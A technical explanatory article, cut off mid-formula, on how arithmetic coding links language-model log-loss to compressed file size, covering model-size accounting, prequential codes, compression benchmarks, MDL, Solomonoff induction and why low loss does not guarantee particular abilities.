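Arithmetic coding, which Pasco and Rissanen published in 1976, encodes a whole text as one message without listing every possible text. It gives each possible text its own interval between 0 and 1, with a width equal to the text's probability, and finds that interval using only next-token predictions.

Suppose that the symbols are a, b and c, always in that order. A model gives them probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 at the start, the same again after "b", and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 after "ba". To encode "bac", the encoder starts with the whole line. At each step it divides the current interval in proportion to the model's probabilities and keeps the part that belongs to the actual next symbol:

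| Text so far | Part for a | Part for b | Part for c | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | b |
| b | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.625 to 0.6875 | 0.6875 to 0.75 | a |
| ba | 0.5 to 0.53125 | 0.53125 to 0.5625 | 0.5625 to 0.625 | c |

Each part includes its lower end but not its upper end, so the final interval is [0.5625, 0.625). Its width is 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16, which is the probability of "bac" under the model.

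The encoder now needs a short binary code for this interval. Each bit selects half of the current interval, starting from the whole line, with 0 for the lower half and 1 for the upper half. The code 1 stands for [0.5, 1), 10 for [0.5, 0.75), 100 for [0.5, 0.625) and 1001 for [0.5625, 0.625). Only the interval for 1001 lies entirely inside the interval for "bac", so the compressed message is 1001. Its length is four bits, which equals the model's total log-loss of 2 + 1 + 1 bits.

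The decoder runs the same model. It reads 1001 as the binary fraction 1/2 + 1/16 = 0.5625 and divides the line exactly as the encoder did:

1. At the start, 0.5625 lies in the part for b, so the first symbol is b.
2. After "b", it lies between 0.5 and 0.625, so the second symbol is a.
3. After "ba", it lies in the part that begins at 0.5625, so the third symbol is c.

The file must also include either the length of the text or a special end-of-text token, so that the decoder stops in the right place.

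#### The overhead

Now suppose a model gives each symbol probability 1/3 every time. The log-loss of "bac" is 3 × log₂ 3, or about 4.75 bits. The final interval runs from 11/27 to 12/27, and the shortest code that lies entirely inside it is 011011, which has six bits. The code's whole range has to fit inside the interval so that later bits in the file cannot change the result.

Rounding adds 1.25 bits in this example, and it always adds less than 2. Suppose the final interval has width P, and we divide the line into equal cells no wider than P/2. Wherever the interval starts, the next cell boundary is less than one cell away, so the full cell after that boundary also fits. Naming a cell this small takes log₂(1/P) bits, rounded up, plus one. The file is therefore always less than two bits longer than the total log-loss, however long the text is. Zhang and colleagues state the same bound for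 averages, with the expected code length between the cross-entropy of the whole text and that cross-entropy plus 2 bits. For a text of 1,000 tokens at 3 bits each, the overhead is less than 0.1%. Delétang and colleagues add that real coders work with numbers of limited precision, but that this adds a negligible number of bits to the file when the precision is 32 or 64 bits.

#### The average waste is the KL divergence

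Ignoring this rounding, the expected file size is the model's expected log-loss, which is the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence. The entropy is the smallest possible expected size, so the divergence is exactly the average number of extra bits needed because the model is imperfect.

For instance, suppose the symbols a, b and c occur independently with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The entropy is 1.5 bits per symbol, while the model that always gives 1/3 uses 1.585 bits. Compared with a code based on the true probabilities, it uses 0.585 bits more for each a and 0.415 bits fewer for each b or c. Since half of the symbols are a, the average waste is 0.5 × 0.585 − 0.5 × 0.415 = 0.085 bits per symbol, which is the KL divergence. A wrong model can therefore give some messages shorter codes ("ccc" takes 4.75 bits instead of 6), but it can't make codes shorter on average.

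A text with probability zero can't be encoded, because its interval has zero width and contains no code. If a model gives zero probability to texts that occur one time in a million, its total variation distance from the data may be only a millionth, but its expected code length is infinite. Goldberg and colleagues fix such a model by averaging it with the uniform distribution, which cuts no probability by more than half and so adds at most one bit per text. Language models don't need this fix, because softmax never outputs zero.

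### Encoder and decoder need identical probabilities

Goldberg and colleagues note that the accuracy of the probabilities affects only the length of the code, so decoding works even with a bad model, provided that the encoder and decoder compute the same probabilities. Even a tiny difference between them can cause a decoding error. Suppose that the decoder's model gives c a probability of 0.499 after "ba" instead of 0.5, and b slightly more than before. The boundary between b and c moves from 0.5625 to 0.562625, so the number 0.5625 now falls in the part for b, and the decoder outputs "bab". In a longer text, the wrong symbol would also change the context for every later prediction.

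Adams, Neubauer and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes*, built compressors of this kind around a model with 500 million weights. Compression is lossless only if the encoder and decoder use the same model, tokenizer, set of allowed tokens, rule for how much earlier text the model sees, and coder settings. These compressors are also slow. On an Nvidia A100 chip, one of the optimized versions compressed about 0.035 megabytes per second, while the standard compressor zstd compressed 587 megabytes per second on an ordinary processor. In the unoptimized version, 97% of the time went into arithmetic coding rather than running the network, because the coder processed the full list of probabilities for every token. The encoder already has the next token, so it needs only that token's interval, and computing just the interval made the program 19 times faster.

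Decoding can fail even when both sides use the same model, because computers round their results and chips that add the same numbers in different orders can get slightly different sums. In *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, Adler and Tang (2026) used the same Llama 3.1 model to encode 100 Wikipedia articles and part of Jane Austen's *Emma* on one MacBook Pro and decode them on another with a different chip. With plain arithmetic coding, none of the files decoded correctly.

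Their fix, PMATIC, writes each token as a string of bits and rounds the model's probability for each bit to the middle of a coarse bin. If a probability is so close to the edge of a bin that the decoder might land in the next one, the encoder sends an extra bit so that the decoder uses the edge instead. With a tolerance of 0.01, every file decoded correctly, but compressed Wikipedia articles were about three times as large as with plain arithmetic coding. With a tolerance of 0.001, every file still failed to decode correctly. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) proposes an alternative without arithmetic coding that relaxes some of PMATIC's assumptions about the size and form of the differences.

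### Turning a compressor into a predictor

The conversion also works in reverse. Take a prefix code with lengths L(x), and let Z be the sum of 2^−L(x) over all messages. Then q(x) = 2^−L(x) ÷ Z is a probability distribution, and

KL(data‖q) = (expected length − entropy) + log₂ Z

By the Kraft inequality, Z is at most 1, so its logarithm is zero or negative. If a compressor's average output length is within 0.1 bits of the entropy, the distribution built from it therefore has a divergence of at most 0.1 bits. This means a near-optimal compressor implicitly defines a near-optimal model of the data, even if its programmer never thought about probabilities.

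To predict the next symbol, compress the text so far with each candidate added and compare the file sizes. The probability of a candidate is proportional to

2^−(length with the candidate − length without it)

Suppose there are three candidates and the text takes 800 bits with "e" added, 801 with "t" and 804 with "q". The weights are in the ratio 16 : 8 : 1, so the probabilities are 64%, 32% and 4%. Adding the chosen symbol and repeating the procedure generates text.

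Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip, a file compressor that replaces repeated strings with references to earlier ones. They gave it 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia article about the House of Lords, ending in the words "he or", and generated 100 more bytes. One continuation included "iswfommeeaa are nombban hm". Given the same text, Chinchilla continued with "she may choose which title to use". This was fluent but differed from the article, in which the peer described remains a member without needing an election.

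The theorem does not guarantee better results from gzip, because gzip's files are far longer than the entropy of English requires. Testing one byte at a time also works poorly with gzip. A repeated phrase saves space only once most of it is there, so the procedure can miss a phrase that would compress well as a whole. File sizes are also whole numbers of bytes, so two candidates either tie or differ by a factor of at least 256 in probability.

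Such compressors miss some patterns entirely. One example is the string made by joining the binary numbers 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. A program of a few lines can print it, but Goldberg and colleagues point out that LZ78, a relative of the method in gzip, fails to compress it, however long the string gets. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This is the ideal compressed size when computing time doesn't matter, but no program can calculate it for every string.

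### What the equivalence does not cover

Everything so far concerns lossless compression. Lossy compression lets the decoder restore only an approximation, as with a JPEG photograph or a summary of a book. A lossless code must encode every detail, including spelling mistakes and the choice between "big" and "large". A good summary leaves out most of these details, and choosing which ones to leave out requires judging what matters. Log-loss does not include that judgment, so a low log-loss does not prove that a model summarizes well.

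In the theorem, the compressed text is the string of bits that the encoder produces, and the model's weights are part of the decoder. The weights alone generally can't restore the training text, because decoding also requires those bits. At Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 nats (2.8 bits) per token, the bits for its 1.4 trillion training tokens would take up about 490 gigabytes. People also call the weights themselves "compressed knowledge" or a compressed copy of the internet. That may be a fair description of what a network learns, but the equivalence between prediction and compression doesn't prove this claim about the network's internals.

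The code length does not include the size of the model. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, notes that the compressed file is useful only to someone who has the model, and that if the decoder's size is not counted, one could store the entire text inside it. The compressed file would then be almost empty.

### What remains when computing time is limited

The proofs also don't account for computation time. Calculating Z requires summing a term for every possible text, which is infeasible for long texts. Goldberg and colleagues survey which results still hold when all the programs must be fast, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. Much of this work belongs to meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to find or recognize short descriptions.

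A fast predictor still yields a fast compressor, since arithmetic coding needs only one set of probabilities per token, but a fast compressor doesn't always yield a fast predictor. Suppose that each text consists of 1,000 scrambled bits, which a cryptographic generator computed from a random 128-bit key, followed by the key itself. A compressor can store just the 128 bits of the key and let the decoder recompute the rest. A predictor works from left to right, so it has to predict the scrambled bits before it sees the key. If the generator is secure, no fast predictor can do noticeably better than chance, so even the best one has a total log-loss of about 1,128 bits. Goldberg and colleagues use this type of construction to show that a fast program can generate texts that no fast predictor can predict, assuming that suitable cryptography exists.

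General methods for turning fast compression into fast learning are therefore limited by cryptography. One of them works only if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, don't exist. Most cryptography depends on such functions, and the survey calls their nonexistence seemingly implausible. A result by Hirahara and Nanashima avoids the assumption by considering one data distribution at a time. It shows that a fast program can generate the text symbol by symbol if and only if each block of the text has a short description given the earlier blocks. But this equivalence holds only for a fixed level of accuracy, because the running time grows roughly like n^(1/ε) for texts of length n and an error of ε. For 1,000 symbols and an error of 10%, that is about 10^30 steps.

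Language models generate text in this way, one token at a time, and the link between log-loss and file size holds for all of them. The survey's results on learning are about idealized programs, however, and the survey says they do not yet provide guarantees for concrete large language models. It leaves open whether meta-complexity can supply a method that turns good compression into good text generation without losing accuracy or speed.

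## Compression when the size of the model is counted

Log-loss gives the size of a compressed file but not the size of the decoder, which could itself contain the whole text. When the decoder includes a language model, the model's weights can be thousands of times larger than the text they help to compress. A fair comparison between compressors therefore counts everything the receiver needs. The two main ways to do this give very different results for large models.

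### Two-part codes

A two-part code sends the model first and then the data encoded with it:

length = log-loss of the data in bits + number of weights × bits per weight + size of the program

Greene calculated this for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, storing each weight in one byte. The text was 1 MB of English news from 2026, published after the models' release. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte.

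| Compressor | Bits per byte, model not counted | Bits per byte, model counted |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| zstd | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 0.80 | 4,801 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 0.66 | 32,001 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion weights | 0.60 | 112,001 |

The weights add a fixed number of bits, which matters less for longer texts, so the best model size depends on how much text there is to compress. The smallest model saves 1.67 bits per byte compared with zstd, and its weights take up 4.8 billion bits, so its total would be smaller than zstd's for anything longer than about 2.88 GB of similar news. By the same arithmetic, the largest model would need about 60 GB of text to beat zstd and about 530 GB to beat the smallest Qwen3 model.

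### Language models against gzip, PNG and FLAC

In 2023 Delétang and colleagues made this comparison on three collections of 1 GB each. One was enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The others were small grayscale patches of photographs from the ImageNet collection and recordings of people reading audiobooks. The language models compressed the data in pieces of 2,048 bytes, starting each piece with no memory of the others, and each weight counted as two bytes. The results are percentages of the original size:

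| Compressor | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, weights counted | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 (used in 7zip) | 23.0 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 17.7 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 1,408.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 |
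| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 14,008.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

Llama 2's weights take up 14 GB, 14 times the size of the text, so counting them raises the compressed size from 8.9% of the original to about 1,409%. With the weights counted, the small Transformer compresses Wikipedia best of these. Its developers trained it on the first tenth of the same file, but a two-part code allows this because the compressed size includes the weights, which contain anything the network memorized.

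Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, yet it compressed images better than PNG and audio better than FLAC when the size of its weights wasn't counted. The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% of raw size for images and 16.4% for audio. Delétang and colleagues attribute the result to in-context learning, in which a model picks up patterns from earlier in its input without changing its weights.

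This result may depend on how the data are fed to the model. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave language models grayscale patches of BBC news photographs, using the tokens that tokenizers reserve for single bytes. The same Llama 2 model expanded the data to 182% of their original size. Gzip reduced them to 65%, so the photographs were not unusually hard to compress. The two teams used different pictures and patch sizes, but I would attribute most of the difference in results to the input format.

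### Prequential codes

The training program can recreate a network's weights from the training data, so there is no need to send them. A prequential code makes use of this. The encoder and the decoder start with identical untrained networks, which they get by using the same random seed, and then repeat three steps:

1. Both networks compute probabilities for the next batch of text.
2. The encoder sends the batch using these probabilities, and the decoder recovers it.
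3. Both sides train their networks on the batch in exactly the same way.

The two networks stay identical throughout, so the compressed file needs to contain only the encoded batches and the program:

length = Σ −log₂ (probability of batch t under the network trained on batches 1 to t − 1) + size of the program

Each term in the sum is the training loss on a batch just before the network learns from it. On a chart of loss per token against tokens read, each batch is a thin bar with its average loss as the height and its number of tokens as the width, so the sum is the area under the training-loss curve. If the loss averages 6 bits per token over the first 100 million tokens and 4 bits over the next 900 million, the area is 0.6 + 3.6 = 4.2 billion bits, or 525 MB.

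This works only for a single pass over the data, because on a second pass the loss would measure how well the network predicts text the decoder already has.

Ten coin tosses show how much the choice of code can matter. If eight of them are heads, sending them one by one with no model takes 10 bits. A two-part code first sends the number of heads, which takes 3.46 bits because there are 11 possibilities, and then sends the tosses using a probability of 80% for heads, which takes 7.22 bits, for a total of 10.7. A prequential code that predicts heads with probability (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2), starting at 50%, takes 8.95 bits regardless of the order of the tosses.

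The difference between sending the weights and using a prequential code is much larger for a language model. At Chinchilla's predicted final loss, its training data compress to about 490 GB, and its weights at 16 bits each add 140 GB. A prequential code replaces those 140 GB with the extra loss from early in training, which is only about 16 GB if we apply Hoffmann and colleagues' original scaling formula to every point in the run. This rough estimate is probably too low, because the formula describes finished training runs, and the loss partway through a longer run is usually higher. Since a prequential code doesn't include the weights, a model with far more of them can still have a shorter code if it learns faster.

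The price is computing time, since the decoder has to repeat the whole training run. It also has to reproduce the encoder's arithmetic exactly.

In *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024) searched for the weighting of training examples at each step that would minimize the area under a loss curve. With the weighting they found, a Transformer with 1.7 million parameters learned simple stories 2.41 times as fast. The curve measured loss on separate target text, and training went over its examples repeatedly, so the area was not exactly the length of a prequential code for the training data.

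### The Hutter Prize and the Large Text Compression Benchmark

Two long-running competitions include the decoder's size in the score, and both use enwik9. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by the size of the compressed file plus a zip archive of the decompressor. Speed and memory do not affect the ranking, and there is no prize money. On March 25, 2026, nncp, which trains a Transformer on the file as it compresses it, ranked first with a total of 107,261,318 bytes, compared with 322,630,796 for gzip. nncp takes nearly three days to decompress the file, while gzip takes 17 seconds.

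By September another program had overtaken nncp. On September 7 tufazip overtook it too, entering in second place with 105,388,353 bytes. He (2026) explains that this total includes the decoder and all pretrained weights. It was the best result from a program that predicts using only a neural network.

The program combines both kinds of code. He first trained a model with 34 million weights and compressed it to 4.33 MB, or about one bit per weight. The decoder copies that model's two layers into the twelve layers of a larger network with 163 million weights, then keeps training the larger network as it decodes the file. At 16 bits each, the larger network's final weights would take up 326 MB, three times the size of the whole entry, but the entry doesn't need to include them because the decoder recreates them.

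Learning from the file itself makes a large difference. *ts_zip* uses a pretrained model with 169 million weights, about as many as tufazip's larger network. It compresses enwik9 to 135,443,237 bytes, not counting the model.

The other competition is the Hutter Prize, which the AI researcher Marcus Hutter started in 2006 and which has a fund of €500,000. The award for a new record is

€500,000 × (old record − new record) ÷ old record

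with a minimum improvement of 1%. According to the prize's website, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, programs must use less than 10 GB of memory and finish in under 50 hours. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, adds that they can't use GPUs, the chips on which developers usually train neural networks. In the latest award listed, from September 2024, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll won €7,950 for fx2-cmix, with a total of 110,793,128 bytes. A later submission built on the same code, *cmix-obias*, includes a small network trained in advance whose weights take up only 23,002 bytes.

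The organizers intend the Hutter Prize to encourage progress toward general AI, because they believe that compressing well is closely related to acting intelligently. A record on one fixed file is weak evidence of such progress. Under the rules, contestants may tune a program to enwik9, and it may fail on every other input. A large pretrained model would also add more bytes than it could save on a 1 GB file, so neither competition measures what such models have learned.

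### Minimum description length and generalization

Minimum description length is the principle of choosing the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, including the description of the model itself. Its users hope that such a model will also predict new data well, and a theorem supports this for two-part codes.

Take any error measure between 0 and 1, such as the share of wrong answers, and m independent examples. For one model chosen before anyone looks at the data, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true error exceeds the error on the examples by more than ε with a probability of at most e^(−2mε²). Now give every possible model h a codeword of L(h) bits in a prefix code, and choose a separate ε for each model so that this probability equals δ × 2^(−L(h)). By the Kraft inequality, these probabilities add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model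 satisfies

true error ≤ error on the examples + √((L(h) × ln 2 + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ 2m)

A model that takes 1,000 bits to describe and makes no mistakes on a million examples has a true error of at most 1.9%, with 99% confidence. This holds even if someone searched through all the models to find it.

The bound is far too weak for a large language model described by listing its weights. With 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, getting the last term down to 10 percentage points would take about 3.9 trillion independent examples. Tokens in the same document are not independent, so the examples would have to be separate documents. A much shorter description of the same network would improve the bound, but ordinary compression does not provide one. Delétang and colleagues found that gzip reduced the weights of one Transformer only to 92% of their original size.

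Prequential codes have a simpler guarantee. If the batches are independent draws from one distribution, each batch is new to the network at the moment it predicts it. The expected loss on that batch is therefore the network's true expected loss at that point in training. Averaged over the run,

expected code length, without the program ÷ number of tokens = average expected log-loss on new text

A short prequential code for the training text means low loss on new text from the same distribution, averaged over the whole training run, regardless of the network's size. This guarantee does not cover text from other distributions or measures of ability other than log-loss.

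### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's predictor

The ideal form of minimum description length allows any computer program as a description, so the length of a string's shortest description is its Kolmogorov complexity. For enwik9, tufazip gives an upper bound of about 105 million bytes on this length, in a programming language that can run tufazip's decoder.

The choice of language changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant. Putting an interpreter in front of a program written in one language turns it into a program in another, and the interpreter has the same length for every string. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it can matter a lot for one particular file, since someone could design a language in which a single short command prints enwik9.

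No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a trillion bits. But that longer program would be a description of the string far shorter than a trillion bits, which is a contradiction. People can show that a string has low complexity by finding a short program that prints it, but in general they can't prove that no shorter program exists.

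In 1964 Ray Solomonoff applied the same idea to prediction. Solomonoff's predictor averages the predictions of every predictor that a computer can run, giving a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)) to a predictor q whose program is ℓ(q) bits long:

S(text) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × q(text)

None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

S(text) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × q(text)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the bound:

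log-loss of S ≤ log-loss of q + ℓ(q), in bits

This holds for every text and every predictor q. If the data come from a computable distribution p, setting q = p and averaging over texts shows that the total KL divergence between p and S is at most ℓ(p), however long the text is. For a source with a million-bit program, the divergence over a billion tokens averages at most 0.001 bits per token.

An equally weighted mixture of 1,024 predictors has a total log-loss at most 10 bits higher than that of the best predictor, even if no one knows in advance which predictor will be best.

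The full version can't run on any computer, because a program would have to determine which of infinitely many programs ever finish. The bound also includes ℓ(q), which depends on the language and could be larger than the text. Finally, the theorem is about S, so its guarantee doesn't apply to a Transformer trained by small adjustments to its weights, which does not average over all programs.

### The arguments of Rae and Sutskever

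Jack Rae's 2023 talk *Compression for AGI* used these ideas to explain why language models work, arguing that the ability to compress is closely related to the ability to generalize. Gu and colleagues cite Rae for the view of training as lossless compression, in which the area under the training-loss curve is the length of the compressed data. The compressed data does not include the network's weights, which answers the objection that a huge network can't be a short description of anything. The equation for prequential codes supports Rae's argument only for log-loss on similar text. Extending the argument to general intelligence depends on the further assumption that predicting such text well requires general abilities.

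Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used compression to explain why unsupervised learning (training on data without labels) works. The puzzle is why learning to predict one collection of text, X, should help with another, Y. The compression argument is that if X and Y have patterns in common, a good enough compressor will use the patterns in X to compress Y further. For example, suppose the best possible compressor takes 100 million bits for X alone and 1 million for Y alone, but 100.4 million for both together. Given X, Y takes only 0.4 million more bits, so X already supplies 0.6 million of the 1 million bits that Y takes alone.

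For Kolmogorov complexity this is a theorem, up to small terms, but a real network may miss the shared patterns entirely. If X contains encrypted messages and Y contains the same messages in plain text, the ideal compressor can use the connection, but a network can't unless it can break the encryption. The argument therefore explains how unlabeled text could help, but experiments are needed to measure how much a given network benefits.

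### Compression of text newer than the model

Developers usually report the held-out loss of a finished model. This figure leaves out the weights, which a two-part code includes, and the losses from early in training, which a prequential code includes. Two models can have the same held-out loss even if one needed ten times as much text to reach it.

Held-out loss also needs no theorem to connect it to generalization, because it already measures generalization to the kind of text in the test. However, the model must not have seen the test text during training. Llama 2's 8.9% on Wikipedia may not meet that condition, because Wikipedia is a common source of training data.

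Li and colleagues therefore tested 14 models on text from 2017 to 2023. They followed 500 Wikipedia articles month by month and also collected BBC news, computer code and scientific papers. Most of the web text that Meta used to train its LLaMA models, released in February 2023, dates from 2017 to 2020. For two of these models, the compressed sizes as percentages of the original were:

| Text | Model | 2017–2022 | 2023 |
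|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 7.42 | 7.75 |
| Wikipedia | LLaMA, 65 billion weights | 3.57 | 4.67 |
| BBC news | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 8.13 | 8.53 |
| BBC news | LLaMA, 65 billion weights | 7.24 | 7.99 |
| Scientific papers | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 9.28 | 9.19 |
| Scientific papers | LLaMA, 65 billion weights | 8.39 | 8.38 |

The larger model's files grew by 31% on Wikipedia and 10% on news, compared with about 5% for the smaller model on both. News from 2023 was itself slightly harder to compress, since gzip's files also grew by 2%. The larger model had probably memorized much more of Wikipedia. Its files for 2023 were 40% smaller than the smaller model's on Wikipedia but only 6% smaller on news. Even the 2023 versions of the Wikipedia articles must have kept many older sentences, so the Wikipedia figures still overstate how well the larger model compresses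 new text.

However, memorization does not explain most of the compression. On news from 2023, the larger model's compressed files were still less than a quarter the size of gzip's, and neither model got worse on scientific papers. Greene's test also supports this, using news from 2026 that the Qwen3 models could not have seen. The largest Qwen3 model compressed the news to 7.5% of its original size, compared with 31% for zstd, and produced files 25% smaller than the smallest Qwen3 model's.

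## What the theorems leave open about abilities

A low held-out loss shows that a model predicts a certain kind of text well. The theorems do not cover abilities such as solving a physics problem or fixing a program, so any link from log-loss to ability has to come from what good prediction requires, which for some text is a great deal. But a model can reach almost any realistic loss while lacking a particular ability, and a very able system can have a very high loss.

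### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in *GPTs are predictors not imitators* that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it. He was replying to the argument that a model trained on human text has no reason to become more capable than the people who wrote it.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a page that lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. Computing a hash is fast, but if the function is secure, the only way to recover the text is to guess inputs and check them. The page's author picks a text, such as a password, computes its hash and writes the hash first, which takes no special skill. A model has to predict the text from the hash.

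Suppose that each password is eight random lowercase letters, with an entropy of 37.6 bits, and that each hash has 256 bits. A model that treats the two as unrelated random strings has a loss of 293.6 bits per line, while an ideal predictor has a loss of only 37.6 bits. The ideal loss is that low because the 209 billion possible passwords produce only that many possible hashes, and each hash identifies its password. To reach that loss, a model would in effect have to try all 209 billion passwords.

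Ordinary text has milder versions of this asymmetry. Scientists write down a result after running the experiment, but a model has to predict it without the experiment. Predicting a particular misspelling requires knowing how the writer spells, though the writer made it without effort. A writer may also spend hours on a sentence that the model must predict with a fixed number of computing steps per token. Log-loss keeps falling as a model gets better at any of these predictions, so the objective does not limit the model to the authors' level of ability.

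Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, found that small models do learn methods that the source of their data never used. In one experiment, a program generated sequences of 512 symbols by looking up probabilities in a table. The program had the full table, so it never estimated anything. The model was given the table with parts missing, followed by the sequence. Its final loss matched the lowest loss possible from looking up the probabilities it was given and estimating the missing ones from the sequence so far.

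In another experiment, similar to the hash example, a program took a row of 32 random bits and updated it four times using rule 30, under which each bit's next value depends on the bit itself and its two neighbors. The model saw the starting row without its first *h* bits and had to predict the final row. It reached the lowest possible loss, *h* bits, but the computation this took grew exponentially with *h*, as expected if the model was testing all 2^h possibilities for the missing bits.

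#### The optimum and a model with a given loss

These experiments support Yudkowsky's claim about what log-loss rewards, but what a particular model learns is a separate question. In the comments on his post, one critic objected that the minimum of a loss function tells us little about what a trained system will do. Another saw no reason to expect near-perfect prediction from networks of realistic size. Yudkowsky answered that he was only rejecting the supposed ceiling. In the post, he concedes that GPT models will not factor large numbers.

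We can infer little about a real model from the optimum, because some abilities barely lower the average loss. If a line with a hash and its password occurs once in 100 million tokens, learning to reverse hashes lowers the average loss by 256 ÷ 100,000,000, or about 0.0000026 bits per token. Chinchilla's divergence from its data is about 90,000 times as large, at 0.16 nats or 0.23 bits per token by the lower of the two estimates. A model could therefore have a much lower loss than Chinchilla without being able to reverse hashes. Training would almost certainly reduce the loss in easier ways first, since they are available almost everywhere else in the text.

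### Rare skills hardly move the average

Hashes are an extreme case, but many useful skills are also rare in text. A skill that saves 10 bits on one token in a million lowers the average loss by 0.00001 bits.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, give a formula for the number of tokens of random text that an ideal observer needs to tell which of two models predicts better. With a 5% risk of error, it comes to

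tokens needed = 2.65 ÷ (difference in log-loss, in nats)

For a difference of 0.1 nats, 27 tokens are enough. For the rare skill, the formula gives about 380,000 tokens, which is too few because the skill comes up only once in a million tokens on average. On text chosen to require the skill, a few tokens would be enough.

A small change in loss can also go with a large change in ability. Suppose a task has 50 steps and every step must be right. Raising the probability of the right token at each step from 90% to 99% lowers the loss by only 0.14 bits per step, but it raises the chance of completing the task from 0.5% to about 60%.

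Dilution is inevitable in practice because text draws on a huge number of rare skills and facts. Gundlach and colleagues nevertheless speculate that most abilities improve as loss falls, some abruptly, and they expect larger models to master ever narrower and rarer abilities. If they are right, the average loss is a fair guide to how many skills a model has, but it doesn't show which ones.

### Text that the data hardly contain

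A low average loss guarantees little about any one kind of text unless that text is common. If it makes up a share w of the data, and the model's overall divergence is D bits per token, then

divergence on that text ≤ D ÷ w

because the divergence on the rest can't be negative. With D = 0.23 bits, the limit for text that makes up 10% of the data is 2.3 bits per token. For text that makes up 1%, it is 23 bits, which is worse than guessing blindly from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (at most 16.6 bits). For text that never occurs, there is no limit at all. A model could match its data perfectly and still do anything whatsoever after a phrase that the data never contain.

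That extreme is mostly a theoretical possibility. A network uses the same weights for familiar and unfamiliar text, so what it learns from familiar text usually affects its predictions on unfamiliar text. But unfamiliar input is normal in practice. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out, most training text does not consist of prompts to a chatbot. How a model responds to such prompts depends on how it generalizes, which the theorems do not determine.

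### Same probabilities, different computations

Log-loss depends only on the probabilities a model assigns, and very different computations can produce the same probabilities. Suppose all the sums in a collection of text use two-digit numbers. A model that has memorized every such sum gets the same loss as one that adds digit by digit, but only the second model can add three-digit numbers.

Finzi and colleagues trained Transformers to predict a row of bits after many updates under a simple rule, rule 54. Some models predicted the final row directly, while others worked through the rows in between. With limited computation, the direct models did better, probably because they learned shortcuts, such as how patterns called gliders move and collide. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step models suddenly overtook them, and the researchers think these models had learned to apply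 the rule itself.

Two models that assign exactly the same probabilities everywhere are a theoretical case, but models with about the same average loss are easy to find, so we should expect differences in method in practice. Experiments that compare models at equal loss are needed to determine how much those differences matter.

### Errors that a long text hides

A model can have a low average log-loss on a long text and still be wrong about the one token that matters. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved a version of this for a copying task, in which a model reads a string of bits and must write it out again. The theorem covers decoder-only Transformers, the usual design for language models, and applies to most position embeddings in use. It assumes that the model always writes its most probable token.

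Suppose there is an infinite string whose every beginning the model copies correctly, giving each right bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, with γ below 1/2. Then for any ε above zero and every large enough length, there is another string of that length that the model copies wrongly, even though

log-loss on that string < −log(1 − γ) + ε

If the model is completely certain of the first string, its loss on the wrongly copied ones approaches zero as they get longer.

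The proof relies on an earlier result that such Transformers are continuous. If two long inputs end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of places, the model's output probabilities are nearly the same for both. Flipping one bit of a very long string that the model copies with confidence therefore hardly changes those probabilities, so the model writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. That error might add 20 bits to the total loss, but only 0.002 bits to the average over 10,000 bits. The error's effect on training shrinks in the same proportion, so training barely corrects it.

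Veličković and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights, using strings of zeros with and without a single 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, the probability of the final 1 fell sharply, while the losses on the two kinds of string moved closer together. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

The theorem guarantees only one failure at each large length, and it measures loss while the model reads its own output instead of the correct string. But long documents in which one word matters, such as a contract with an added "not", are common. A low average loss on such a document is weak evidence that the model took the word into account.

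#### Equal-perplexity curves

Averaging is not the only problem, because log-loss combines accuracy with confidence. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two answers, is right with probability a, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. Its log-loss is

L = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

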